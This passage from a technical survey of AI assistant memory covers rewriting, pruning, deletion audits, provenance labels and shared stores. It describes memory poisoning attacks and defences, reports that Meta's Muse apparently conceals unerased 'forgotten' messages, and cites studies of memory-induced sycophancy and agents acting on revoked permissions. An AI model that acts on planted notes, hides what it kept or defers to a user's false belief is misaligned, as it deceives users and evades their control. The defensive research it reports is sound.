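*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared episodes and lessons on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld with three models. On average, agents succeeded in 53.5% of tasks when they retrieved episodes, 49.0% with lessons, and 49.3% with both. In the combined version, lessons and episodes shared a limited space, so the lessons may have pushed out useful episodes. The best method kept only episodes and succeeded in 59.9% of tasks. For each task, the agent either used the episodes directly or had a model write guidance from them, then discarded the guidance afterwards.

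Deleting a wrong rule may not remove the error if the episodes it shaped are still in the store. Those episodes record the actions the agent took under the rule, and a model that reads them later may infer the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

Another option is to keep both the short lessons and the full records, and link them. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets a list of short lessons that are never rewritten. Each lesson links to an explanation of why the original attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full record. The agent is supposed to open these when a lesson lacks a detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed attempt. Over eight sets of tasks, agents scored 90.2 with the links, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 79.5 with no memory. They opened the records more often on hard tasks (44% of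 runs) than on easy ones (22%).

Lee and colleagues built the memory once and didn't add to it, so their test can't show how well the method works after a year of new and conflicting lessons. Even so, links to the original sessions are a good safeguard for an assistant. Before applying "keep emails under five sentences" to an email to Rita, the assistant could open the session that lesson came from and see that the user was shortening a message to a client.

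### Limiting what a rewrite can remove

By default, OpenClaw blocks a nightly rewrite that removes more than 25% of the previous entries. This limit would have blocked the merger of 50 ALFWorld entries into one, which removed at least 98% of them. The document that shrank to 122 tokens had no separate entries to count, so a program would have had to compare its length before and after the rewrite.

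A limit on the number of entries does not protect against slower damage. In another ALFWorld run, GPT-5-nano rewrote a memory 200 times, and the number of entries stayed between 38 and 50 for most of that time. The number of tasks Qwen3.5-27B completed using the memory fell from 41 of 48 to 22, compared with 19 without a memory. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries began with advice to light objects with a desk lamp, which was relevant to only 8 of the 48 tasks. The memory had also lost the useful fact that an agent can cool an object without first putting it in the fridge.

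OpenClaw keeps the wording of entries that the model doesn't merge or replace, but merging entries can still remove a condition without exceeding the 25% limit. OpenClaw hasn't published tests of that limit, so it is best understood as protection against accidents.

### Testing the new version before using it

A developer can give an agent the same tasks with the old store and the new one. An average score isn't enough for this, because new successes can hide new failures. Lee and colleagues therefore measure both. In their comparison, *B* is 1 if the agent usually solves a task without memory, and *M* is 1 if it solves the task with memory:

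$$\text{Gain} = P(M=1 \mid B=0) \qquad \text{Regression} = P(M=0 \mid B=1)$$

The same formulas apply to two versions of a store, where *B* is the old version and *M* is the new one. When Lee and colleagues reran tasks that agents usually solved, the agents failed 9.7% of them even without a memory. Regression was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the linked records.

Jayaram and colleagues saw about 32 of 168 tasks switch between success and failure across identical runs, while the total number of successes hardly changed. They now ignore differences of fewer than five tasks. A developer who runs twenty test tasks once would notice a collapse in the assistant's performance, but probably not the loss of one useful lesson.

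Removing a suspicious entry and running the test again can be more informative. On WebShop, Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed one of eight workflows. Its instructions were to keep turning to the next page of results until something suitable appeared, but they didn't define "suitable". Without this workflow, GPT-5.4-mini made 14 perfect purchases out of 50 instead of 7, and turned the page 181 times instead of 421. The model had written the workflow from 128 perfect purchases.

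Jayaram and colleagues found a bad lesson in a similar way. The lesson, drawn from several episodes, was to keep loading pages of results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. The number of episodes behind a lesson shows how often a model drew that conclusion, not whether it is right.

### Stronger models and personal facts

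Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let four stronger models manage their own memory in OpenCode, a coding agent, where they could inspect, revise and delete anything. These are their scores on 50 ARC-AGI puzzles, in percent:

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

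A score that fluctuates will almost always end below its maximum, so the last column is easier to interpret when compared with the first. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each solved five fewer puzzles than they did without a memory, GLM solved the same number, and Sonnet solved four more. Differences of this size could be due to chance, but one would expect a clear improvement after 400 steps of experience, and three of the four models had none. Leading models have since improved, and GPT-6 Astra, for example, may do better.

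These experiments all involve lessons for tasks. A lesson has to work in situations the model hasn't seen, so the model must guess which conditions matter. "The user lives in Lisbon" requires no such guess, and the user can easily check it. Personal facts are therefore less likely to be overgeneralised, but preferences are closer to lessons, as the notes about emails show.

A rewrite can still lose facts. It could leave out the nut allergy, which the user mentioned only once, just as IBM's first summary left out the one-off lessons.

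Personal facts also change, unlike the correct answers in these experiments. An assistant that kept every episode and never revised anything would avoid the damage described here, but it would keep retrieving the Lisbon address after the user moved. An assistant can instead mark that entry as superseded and add the new address, without rewording the allergy note.

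## Pruning and deletion

If an assistant marks old entries as superseded and never removes any, its store only grows. This becomes a problem when near-duplicates and outdated facts turn up in a search, but hiding them from search can prevent that without deleting anything. Keeping them takes little disk space. At 100,000 tokens each working day, six months of work come to about 50 MB of text, as much as a few minutes of video.

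### Keeping a fact without using it

*What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) separates deciding what to keep from deciding what may influence the next answer. In July, the Lisbon address would mislead an assistant looking for a gym, but the user still needs it for the tax return.

Hiding everything old doesn't work either. Suppose the user mentions in April that a firm called Fjell has its office near Oslo's central station, and in June that they have joined Fjell. To give directions to work, the assistant needs both facts, even though the April one may be older than the superseded note about the Lisbon employer.

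Li and Li's system, RD-Forget, decides for each question:

1. An archive keeps every original observation.
2. When a question comes in, a language model reads the history and extracts the facts that the question requires, along with older facts that they replaced. It gives each fact a slot made up of a subject, a relation and a scope, such as the user's current employer.
3. The software marks an older fact as superseded only if a current fact has the same slot. Fjell's location has a different slot from the user's employer, so it stays active.
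4. For a question about the present, the software leaves superseded facts out. For a question about the past, or about how something changed, it lets them back in.
5. A model ranks the remaining facts, and a program adds them to the context until they fill 2,048 tokens.

"RD" refers to rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress data for a given loss. Here the aim is to find the set of facts *Z* that costs the answer to question *q* the least accuracy and still fits the budget *B*:

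$$Z^*(q) \in \arg\min_{Z \subseteq C(q)} D_q(Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m \in Z} c(m) \le B$$

*C*(*q*) is the set of candidates, *D*<sub>q</sub> the expected loss, and *c*(*m*) the length of a fact plus eight tokens. The software relies on the model's choices in steps 2 and 5 instead of calculating the loss.

Li and Li switched off parts of the system and tested it with GPT-5.6-Luna on 86 questions from LoCoMo, 78 on updated facts from LongMemEval, and 100 on MemoryAgentBench's numbered statements. These are the percentages of correct answers:

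| Version | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.9 | 93.6 | 74 |
| Replaced facts stay active | 68.6 | 60.3 | 51 |
| Model extracts facts before it knows the question | 77.9 | 82.1 | 56 |
| No shared slots | 86.0 | 89.7 | 64 |
| Superseded facts never come back | 88.4 | 91.0 | 65 |

Hiding replaced facts made the biggest difference, but the effect is probably smaller than the second row shows. In that version, the answering model received the old facts labeled "active" and without the dates that prevented most errors caused by outdated facts in Murshed's test.

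RD-Forget also beat ACE and ReasoningBank by 1 to 26 points on these three tests, with all four models that Li and Li tried. Those two methods were built to save lessons from tasks, so they are weak baselines for questions about changing facts. The histories were also short enough for a model to reread in full for each question. The numbered statements came to about 6,000 tokens, and the LongMemEval questions came with only the relevant sessions. With an archive of 13 million tokens, a search would have to narrow down the history first, and the size of the archive would matter again.

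### A forgetting curve and a nut allergy

The oldest rules for removal go by age and use. MemoryBank, a 2023 system by Zhong and colleagues, borrows from Hermann Ebbinghaus, a psychologist who measured in the 1880s how quickly he forgot lists of meaningless syllables. It gives each memory a retention value

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

where *t* is the number of days since the last recall and *S* is the strength of the memory. *S* starts at 1, and each recall raises it by 1 and sets *t* back to zero. The lower *R* is, the more likely the system is to forget the memory. After five days without a recall, *R* is 0.007 for a memory with *S* = 1 and 0.37 for one with *S* = 5.

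Suppose the user mentions the nut allergy once and, on the same day, asks for the morning summary to end with a pun. The assistant recalls the pun request every morning, so after 30 days its strength is 31, and its *R* is still 0.97 a full day after the last recall. The allergy has not been recalled because nobody has asked about food, and its *R* is about one in ten trillion. To have a 50% chance of being kept for a year without a recall, the allergy would need a strength of 365 / ln 2 ≈ 527, which means 526 earlier recalls.

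The curve estimates how likely the assistant is to need a memory again, and it may do that reasonably well. But the value of keeping a memory also depends on what happens if it is missing:

$$\text{value} = P(\text{needed}) \times \text{cost of not having it}$$

MemoryBank's formula doesn't account for a memory's importance. A designer can add this by rating each memory, as the Generative Agents software did in its simulated town, or by exempting whole categories, such as health, from pruning. According to Li and Li, FadeMem, a 2026 system by Wei and colleagues, combines adaptive decay with relevance and frequency of access, and also resolves conflicts and merges memories.

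Frequent use can also protect an entry that should be deleted. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a research-collecting tool that Illingworth had told to return only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material on AI in education later came out as preprints and white papers, which the rule excluded for months without causing an error. Because a rule like this takes effect on every run, a program that prunes by lack of use would remove it last.

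### Removing nodes from a graph

In a graph, the software can also consider how well connected a memory is. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, give each point in their graph, such as a person, a place or a preference, the score

$$0.35 \cdot \text{recency} + 0.25 \cdot \text{frequency} + 0.20 \cdot \text{centrality} + 0.20 \cdot \text{newness}$$

Recency halves every 90 days after the last access. Frequency grows with the logarithm of the number of accesses, and centrality with the logarithm of the number of links. Newness halves every 1,000 turns of conversation after the point is created. Under the design, the software removes each point that scores below 0.10, along with its links, every 400 turns.

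This keeps memories much longer than MemoryBank's curve does. If the allergy has one link, worth 0.1 for centrality, and the user exchanges 500 turns a month with the assistant, the allergy's score is about 0.13 after six months without a recall. After a year it is 0.04, so the system still deletes the allergy eventually. Lisbon, which has links to the flat, the dentist, the old firm and dozens of meetings, keeps a high centrality long after the move. Removing a poorly connected point can also cut a path that a search needs, such as the one from the new job to the parking permit.

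Rusu and colleagues loaded the chat histories for all 500 LongMemEval questions into one graph and pruned it once:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 27,021 | 24,368 |
| Links | 46,538 | 43,978 |
| Size | 440.6 MB | 398.6 MB |
| Correct answers | 30.0% | 28.4% |

The small drop in accuracy could be due to chance. But pruning didn't improve the answers, and 42 MB of disk space costs almost nothing. When each question had its own small graph, 45.4% of the answers were correct, so the large graph did make answering harder, partly because it mixed up the lives of many people. Removing a tenth of the points recovered none of that loss. The test is also weak evidence about pruning by use, because the software pruned before answering any questions, when access counts reflected only how often the chats had mentioned something.

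(The graph wasn't a great success to begin with. A plain search of the raw text answered 53.6% correctly in the small stores.)

Deleting redundant entries can lose information, because most duplicates aren't identical. Rusu and colleagues' software treats a new point as a repeat if an existing one has the same type and title, or if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.92. The first test would merge two coworkers named Rita into one person, and the second could merge two parking permits with different numbers.

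### Agents copy the episodes they retrieve

A more direct approach is to measure whether an entry helps. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tried this with three agents that saved their own past attempts and retrieved similar ones as examples. All three ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It had 2,392 tasks and retrieved four past attempts for each.
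- AgentDriver plans the path of a car for the next three seconds. It had 2,000 tasks and retrieved one attempt.
- The CIC-IoT Agent identifies types of attack from network traffic. It had 1,200 tasks and retrieved three attempts.

The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the saved output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and found it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 too. The correlation alone doesn't prove that agents copy, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers let AgentDriver retrieve the same examples but replaced the saved outputs with correct ones, and it immediately did better. When the agent had saved all its attempts, it fell further behind this corrected version as the run continued, because it copied its errors, saved the copies and then copied those.

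What the agents saved therefore had a large effect on their success rates, shown here in percent:

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

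When the health-record agent saved every attempt, its memory grew from 100 examples to 2,411, and it did worse than with the original 100. The last row, which Xiong and colleagues present as a stand-in for human review, is an ideal case because it relies on an answer key. A person reviewing drafts for a personal assistant doesn't have one.

### Deleting what didn't help

Some bad examples get into the memory anyway, and some good ones stop being useful. Xiong and colleagues compared two rules for removing them. The first deletes an example if the agent has retrieved it no more than α times in a given period. If the agent does *T* tasks in that period and retrieves *K* examples for each, at most *TK* / (α + 1) of the old examples can survive, however many there were before.

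The second rule looks at results. It deletes attempt *i* if the agent has retrieved it more than *n* times and the tasks in which it served as an example went badly on average:

$$f_i > n \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{f_i}\sum_{m=1}^{f_i} \Phi_m \le \beta$$

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the number of retrievals, Φ<sub>m</sub> the quality of the result each time, and β the minimum average quality. If the assistant has used an old proposal as a model for six new ones and the user accepted only one, the average is 0.17. With *n* = 5 and β = 0.5, the assistant deletes the old proposal. This rule can delete good examples, because a failure lowers an example's average even if the assistant retrieved it along with three bad ones, or if the task was so hard that no example would have helped.

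When quality was judged against the right answers, the second rule raised the health-record agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged quality instead, the rule lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1% and the driving agent's from 37.0% to 34.0%, apparently because the model's mistakes caused the rule to delete good examples.

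Deleting unused attempts was less risky. When the health-record agent saved only correct attempts, this rule cut its memory from 1,012 to 302 with no loss of accuracy. Using both rules left 248 attempts and reached 42.9%. (The paper's formula for the combination deletes only attempts that fail both tests. But the memory ended up smaller than with either rule alone, so the software evidently deleted attempts that failed either one.)

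These agents did one kind of task thousands of times, so an attempt they hadn't retrieved for a while was probably similar to others in the store. But in a personal assistant's memory, an entry that the assistant never retrieves may be the only record of an allergy. Pruning by use is therefore reasonable for task episodes, but for facts about a person it is safer to hide what the user has replaced, merge true duplicates, and leave rare entries alone.

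### When the user asks the assistant to forget

Hiding isn't enough when a user wants something gone. Suppose the user mentions that Rita is pregnant and hasn't told the firm, and asks the assistant a day later to forget it. By then, the information may be in many places:

- the transcript, and a summary of it from compaction
- a daily note, and the search index built from that note
- a page about Rita that the nightly consolidation has updated
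- earlier versions of these files, and backups of the whole store
- a lesson such as "don't plan site visits for Rita after January", which doesn't mention the pregnancy but gives it away

If the assistant deletes a remark only from the daily note, the next consolidation may save it again from the transcript. A note telling the assistant not to save the remark would have to describe it. Complete archives and saved versions protect a store from bad rewrites, but they make this problem worse because they are designed to make removed content recoverable. To delete every copy, the software needs a record of which entries came from which conversation.

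*Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that deletion must still work after an agent has turned the content into a skill or a model has absorbed it into its weights. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent assistants, says deletion is widely but wrongly assumed to be a solved problem. There are few good figures on how much data remains after deletion. Tokenfeed's *AI agents remember everything forgetting is harder than it looks*, a news summary, mentions a study in which deleted data was still recoverable from summaries in about 20% of cases.

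Storing everything on the user's own device doesn't guarantee that deleted data is gone. Priyadarshini's *Researchers develop a new forensic tool that can recover deleted AI chats* (2026) reports that a Georgia Tech team can restore deleted conversations from local AI apps and rebuild them into a working session.

### What five assistants still knew

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested deletion in five commercial assistants in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two people with 83 personal attributes, from diet and family to illnesses and passport numbers, and chose unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. They then chatted with the assistants as these people. The details came up naturally in one version of the chats and appeared in pasted text with phrases like "remember this" in the other. Finally, the researchers deleted all memories and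 chats and asked about each attribute.

The table gives the percentage of answers that revealed the attribute, first with saved memories switched on and then after complete deletion:

| Assistant | Details mentioned naturally | Details with "remember this" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 → 26.7 | 45.5 → 28.3 |
| Copilot | 24.8 → 23.8 | 33.3 → 1.9 |
| Replika | about 26 → 13.4 | about 21 → 17.8 |
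| Claude | 10.1 → 0.6 | 19.4 → 5.0 |
| Gemini | 10.3 → 0.0 | 21.4 → 7.9 |

ChatGPT still revealed an invented user's bowel disease and estrangement from their parents, and Replika revealed self-harm. Some of the other answers may be lucky guesses, since living with a partner is easier to guess than a passport number.

Copilot's results are odd because deletion barely worked in one version but worked almost completely in the other, which had stored more to begin with. Timing might explain part of this. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's help pages, the memory summary built from a deleted chat can survive for another 30 days. If other companies have similar delays, an audit soon after deletion would find more remaining information than an audit a few months later. Such a delay would still matter to a user who shares an account and expects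 the information to be gone the same day.

Users also can't ask an assistant to delete what they don't know it has. *Always-On Agents* cites an audit of 2,050 ChatGPT memories, 96% of which the system had created without a request from the user. In the first version of Jarin and colleagues' test, before deletion, ChatGPT's memory page showed 33 of the 83 attributes. Asking ChatGPT what it remembered brought up 26, while separate questions about each attribute brought up 59. Claude's page showed as many attributes as the separate questions found. Gemini and Copilot showed none.

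An assistant that seems to have forgotten something may also reveal it later in another context. Some health details came out only when the researchers gave the assistants a task, not when they asked directly. So a user who checks a deletion by asking "What do you know about Rita?" could get an answer that doesn't mention Rita's pregnancy and still find it reflected in next month's travel plan.

### A "forget" that leaves the message

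When a user tells Muse, Meta's personal assistant, to forget something, the original message may stay visible in the chat, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (October 2026). Muse's internal instructions are not to mention this or present the message as something it failed to erase. WebWire's *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?* (2026), a press release about a project by Mila and Mozilla, instead describes a personal agent whose "Forget" function hides messages from the user without erasing them. It attributes this to an investigation it doesn't name, which is probably TIME's.

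A user can scroll up to find a message and may be able to delete it. Other copies are harder to reach. According to TIME, Muse updates its files on users and their contacts every hour and analyses the day's conversations every night. The files cover people who don't use Muse, so someone could be in a colleague's files without having an account from which to request deletion.

Muse also sends general lessons to Meta, such as when its reminders are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Removing these details helps protect users' privacy but also makes it hard to trace a lesson to a particular user. If a user later asks Muse to forget a conversation, Meta may have no way to find the lessons that came from it.

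## Recording where a memory came from and controlling who changes it

Meta removes names from Muse's lessons on purpose. In an ordinary memory store, the source of a claim often gets lost by accident, because a model that summarises a conversation keeps the claim and leaves out who made it. Suppose the user's assistant saves three notes about the move to Oslo in June:

| What happened | What the assistant saved | What it might do in July |
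|---|---|---|
| The user wrote, "I think the deposit is three months' rent, but I haven't checked." | "The deposit is three months' rent." | Transfer that amount |
| A moving company's web page recommended its full insurance. | "Book full insurance for the move." | Buy the insurance |
| The assistant suggested ending the Lisbon lease on July 31, and the user changed the subject. | "The Lisbon lease ends on July 31." | Write to the landlord |

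Any of these notes may turn out to be right. But the user hasn't decided anything yet, and someone reading the notes in July couldn't tell that from the text.

### The same claim from two sources

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this failure authority collapse. By authority they mean what a claim's source entitles an agent to do with it. A calendar can establish that Thursday is free, for example, but it can't establish that the user wants a meeting then. A saved memory *m* has too much authority when

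$$\widehat{\Pi}(m) \nsubseteq \Pi(\ell)$$

where Π(ℓ) is the set of uses that the original source permits, and the left side is the set of uses that the saved text seems to permit.

The researchers made 350 pairs of conversations by adding claims to 50 customer-service conversations. The user states the claim in one version of each pair. In the other, the same claim comes only from the assistant or from outside material, and the user never adopts it. Both versions lead to the same later task, which the agent can complete only by using the claim. The researchers ran the pairs through seven models, each with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, mostly taken from existing systems such as Mem0, Graphiti and Letta.

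Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one had saved none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims and gave too much authority to 17.8%, so more than two thirds of the claims they kept lost the limits on their use. Among claims that the models were told to keep, an instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement reduced the failure rate from 55.8% to 9.9%.

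Zhan and colleagues then gave the claims directly to models that could act on them. These are the average percentages of cases in which the model took the action:

| What the model received | Source did not permit the action | Source permitted it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5 | 53.6 |
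| The claim with a correct authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| The claim with both | 2.7 | 53.9 |

When given only the claim, the models acted equally often in both cases, so they could not tell the two apart. Adding the warning made them act less often but did not help them distinguish the cases. A label worked much better than a description, although GPT-5.4 mini still acted wrongly 33.1% of the time when it had only the label.

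In a complete pipeline, another model identified the message each memory came from, and a program turned the speaker's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 to none, while the number of permitted tasks completed hardly changed (139 and 140). The labels couldn't help when the model had failed to save a claim.

This policy treats everything the user states as authorised, so it would accept the guess about the deposit. It might also accept an email from Rita that the user pastes into the chat. An entry therefore needs to record both who was speaking and how certain they were.

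### When the user's belief becomes evidence

An accurate record of a user's words can still mislead the model. Suppose a user once said they learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks whether it is. The model may retrieve the remark and agree with it. *MemSyco-Bench* uses the term memory-induced sycophancy for cases where the model follows what the user once believed or preferred when it should follow the evidence.

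The benchmark hides such remarks in long conversations and has five kinds of task. In three of them, a memory is related to the question but shouldn't decide the answer, because the question is factual, the memory applies to something else, or better evidence contradicts it. In the other two, the model must use a preference, or use the current one after the preference has changed.

On the factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% correctly without a memory. With the seven memory systems tested, it answered between 56.3% and 63.4% correctly, and the share of answers that followed the user's mistaken belief rose from 18.7% to between 32.0% and 42.7%. Giving the model the full conversation lowered accuracy to 61.7%, about as much as the best memory system did, so the main problem is how the model treats the user's mistaken remark once it sees it.

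With the full conversation in the context window, an instruction to use memory only when appropriate raised accuracy by 31.6 points when a memory contradicted the evidence. But it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for personal preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 10 to 28 points on average. The researchers conclude that the question reinforces the memory's influence, but it may also simply lead the model to abandon correct answers.

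Saving "the user believes that the Great Wall is visible from space" would at least record the claim as a belief rather than a fact. Labels also have some effect on small models. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the label that identified an outdated entry as a note, their Qwen3 models relied on the entry 23 to 39 percentage points more often.

### Labels that the model cannot write

Memory poisoning exploits the loss of a memory's source. An attacker plants text where an assistant will read it, the assistant saves it, and the note influences later sessions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that anything an agent reads can affect what it decides to save, so the attacker doesn't need access to the memory store.

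A filter that looks for suspicious wording can miss a planted note if summarising has removed that wording. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,680 web pages. Two such filters let through 61% and 69% of the unauthorised actions.

Their alternative ignores what a note claims about itself. The software around the model records where each piece of text came from, in fields that the model can't edit. A note that contains the words "the user confirmed this" gains nothing from them. The sources have a fixed order, from unknown and external through trusted tools and the user's history to things the user has explicitly confirmed and system rules. A claim *q* in a memory can have no more authority than the weakest source *o* that supports it:

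$$\text{auth}(q) \le \min_{o \,\in\, \text{supp}(q)} \text{auth}(o)$$

Before the agent acts, a program compares this value with the risk of the action. An external source is enough for looking something up, but a purchase needs the user's confirmation. The assistant could compare prices because of the note about insurance, but it couldn't treat the note as permission to make the purchase.

On 30 invented attacks, memories written by Qwen2.5-14B led to the unauthorised action 93% of the time without the gate and never with it. The gate also let all 12 confirmed actions through. The zero follows almost directly from the rule, because the labels in this test were correct. More informative are the tests with damaged labels:

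- When 20% of the source information was missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4% of the legitimate actions went through.
- When 10% of the confirmations were forged, 8.8% of the attacks succeeded.
- When 10% of the actions had too low a risk label, 11.2% succeeded.

The gate also takes up the user's time, since more actions need confirmation. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether people grow tired of these requests and start approving everything.

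### Excluding untrusted text

OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes similar labels, which the software keeps in database columns. Text has the origin "owner" if the user typed it, "agent" if the assistant derived it from the user's words, "untrusted" if it came from web pages or other people, and "system" if it is an instruction from the software. Nightly consolidation drops untrusted and system text, however high it scores, before passing the remaining candidates to the model.

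Lowering the scores of untrusted notes would be a weaker defence. If OpenClaw subtracted 0.2 from each, a planted note that came up in enough different searches could still reach the full 1.0 before the deduction, and the remaining 0.8 would pass the 0.75 threshold.

OpenClaw also never automatically inserts untrusted notes from its ordinary memory files into a conversation. The assistant can still find these notes by searching. They come with a warning, but the assistant may still treat them as true. OpenClaw's developers concede that these measures don't stop every poisoning attack.

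The labels have to follow the text as the assistant works with it. Once a tool has returned something from the web, OpenClaw treats everything the assistant writes as untrusted until the user's next message. This works only if the tool declares that its result came from the web. If the assistant reads a downloaded file from the disk, OpenClaw can treat the summary as the assistant's own work. The untrusted label also seems to end too early in some conversations, because the assistant can repeat a web page's claim after the user's next message.

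Recalled text could also lose its label, because a copy saved from the transcript would seem to come from the assistant. This is another reason OpenClaw removes recalled text before looking for new entries.

Strict exclusion can also exclude good notes. When OpenClaw saves notes shortly before compaction, it gives the whole file the label of its least trusted part. If the user mentions a nut allergy the same day the assistant summarises a restaurant's website, the note about the allergy can become ineligible for promotion.

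According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, even the long-term file, MEMORY.md, can become untrusted after the user corrects a line in a text editor. OpenClaw doesn't record that change, so the file no longer matches the last recorded version when the assistant next edits it. OpenClaw then marks the whole file as untrusted and stops loading it automatically. It writes a warning to a log, but a user who doesn't read logs will notice only that the assistant no longer remembers things it used to.

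### Permissions and old versions

OpenClaw users can exclude whole sources, such as Gmail, from consolidation. But a session that handles email can still edit MEMORY.md directly if its tools allow it, so users have to restrict those tools separately.

With Anthropic's hosted agents, the file system rejects any write to a read-only store. A developer can attach up to eight stores to a session, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. An architecture firm could keep its proposal rules in a read-only store and give each employee's assistant a separate store for personal notes. An attacker's web page then couldn't get the assistant to change the firm's rules. But the assistant also couldn't correct a mistake in those rules, and it could still copy a wrong rule into its own notes.

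Nobody can edit the old versions of a note. To undo a change, the developer retrieves an old version and writes its content back. This also removes any good edits made to the note since that version, and it doesn't correct other notes that the assistant derived from the bad one. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent versions of an existing note for longer. If a developer discovers in August that a note went wrong in June, the last good version may be gone.

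A version history identifies the session that wrote a note, but someone has to read the transcript to learn whether the claim came from the user or a web page. OpenClaw's audit log contains even less, listing who did what and whether it worked but no message text or file names. Omitting these protects the user's privacy, but the log can't show what the assistant read before it made a mistake.

### Two agents and one note

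Agents that share a store can overwrite each other's work even when there is no attacker. Suppose two assistants at the firm open the same note about the Almeida proposal. One is adding that Rita has checked the price, and the other is adding that the client wants the text in Portuguese.

| Step | Without a check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both assistants read version 1. | Both read version 1 and its hash, a short code computed from the content. |
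| 2 | The first adds Rita's check and saves version 2. | The first does the same, and the hash changes. |
| 3 | The second adds the language to its copy of version 1 and saves version 3. | The second tries to save with the old hash, and the store refuses. |
| 4 | Rita's check is missing from version 3. | The second reads version 2, adds the language and saves version 3 with both facts. |

A lost update occurs when several agents write to the same entry at once and the last write overwrites the others. In a test in *S-Bus* (2026) with four agents, some work disappeared this way in all 20 trials, without an error message.

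Anthropic's API offers the check for updates, but the developer has to request it. OpenClaw makes a similar comparison just before it replaces MEMORY.md after consolidation. If the file has changed in the meantime, OpenClaw abandons the rewrite and tries to add the new entries at the end instead. A few milliseconds still pass between the comparison and the replacement.

Every refusal costs another read and usually another call to the model. If *n* agents keep trying at the same moment and one succeeds in each round, they need

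$$n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

attempts, or 10 for four agents. The check also covers only one note at a time. If one assistant writes in the client's file that Almeida wants Portuguese and another writes in the calendar that Almeida wants English, both updates succeed. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists such lasting contradictions among the main failures of shared stores, along with outdated copies, lost sources and leaks to agents that shouldn't see an entry.

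### Why a remembered approval is not a permission

Suppose that in April the user allowed the assistant to send proposals without asking, and in June withdrew this permission after the mistake with the unchecked price. The store contains notes of both decisions. The April note came from the user, so checking its source reveals no problem.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested nine models on nine cases of this kind, such as an old rule that one reviewer is enough to approve a software release. In Graphiti, and in Mem0 with its filter for expired entries switched off, the search ranked the withdrawn rule above its replacement every time. The models received the text of both rules without dates or status, and took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Instructing them to disregard superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing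 showed which rule was superseded. Removing withdrawn rules from the search results reduced the rate to zero.

That filter works only if someone has marked the old rule. When the researchers entered the rules as ordinary text and left the marking to the software, Graphiti marked the old rule in four of the nine cases and Mem0 in none. Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that also looks for contradictions and withholds the older statement. With Mem0, the guard prevented every forbidden action in this second test, but the version without the expiry filter also withheld 6 of 24 current facts.

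An access control has to work even when the model reads the wrong note. It checks permission when the assistant acts, in a system the model can't edit. Each permission covers a particular person, action and period. If the user has withdrawn the assistant's right to send email, the note from April can still mislead the model, but the mail program won't send the proposal.

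## Training models to manage their own memory

Most developers use instructions to improve the notes an assistant writes, but a model may follow them unevenly. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, replaces some of these instructions with practice. A model works through many recorded conversations, saving, updating, deleting, searching and summarising as it goes, and then answers questions about them. Training adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned high rewards.

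This training happens before anyone uses the assistant. It changes the model's weights to teach it how to take notes, while facts about a user, such as an address, still go into the memory store. Hu and colleagues describe a gradual shift from systems that rely on instructions alone, to systems trained for some memory operations, to systems trained for all of them.

### Memory operations as actions

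Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, write the problem as a loop:

$$s_t = (C_t, M_t, T) \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) \qquad \theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\,[R(\tau)]$$

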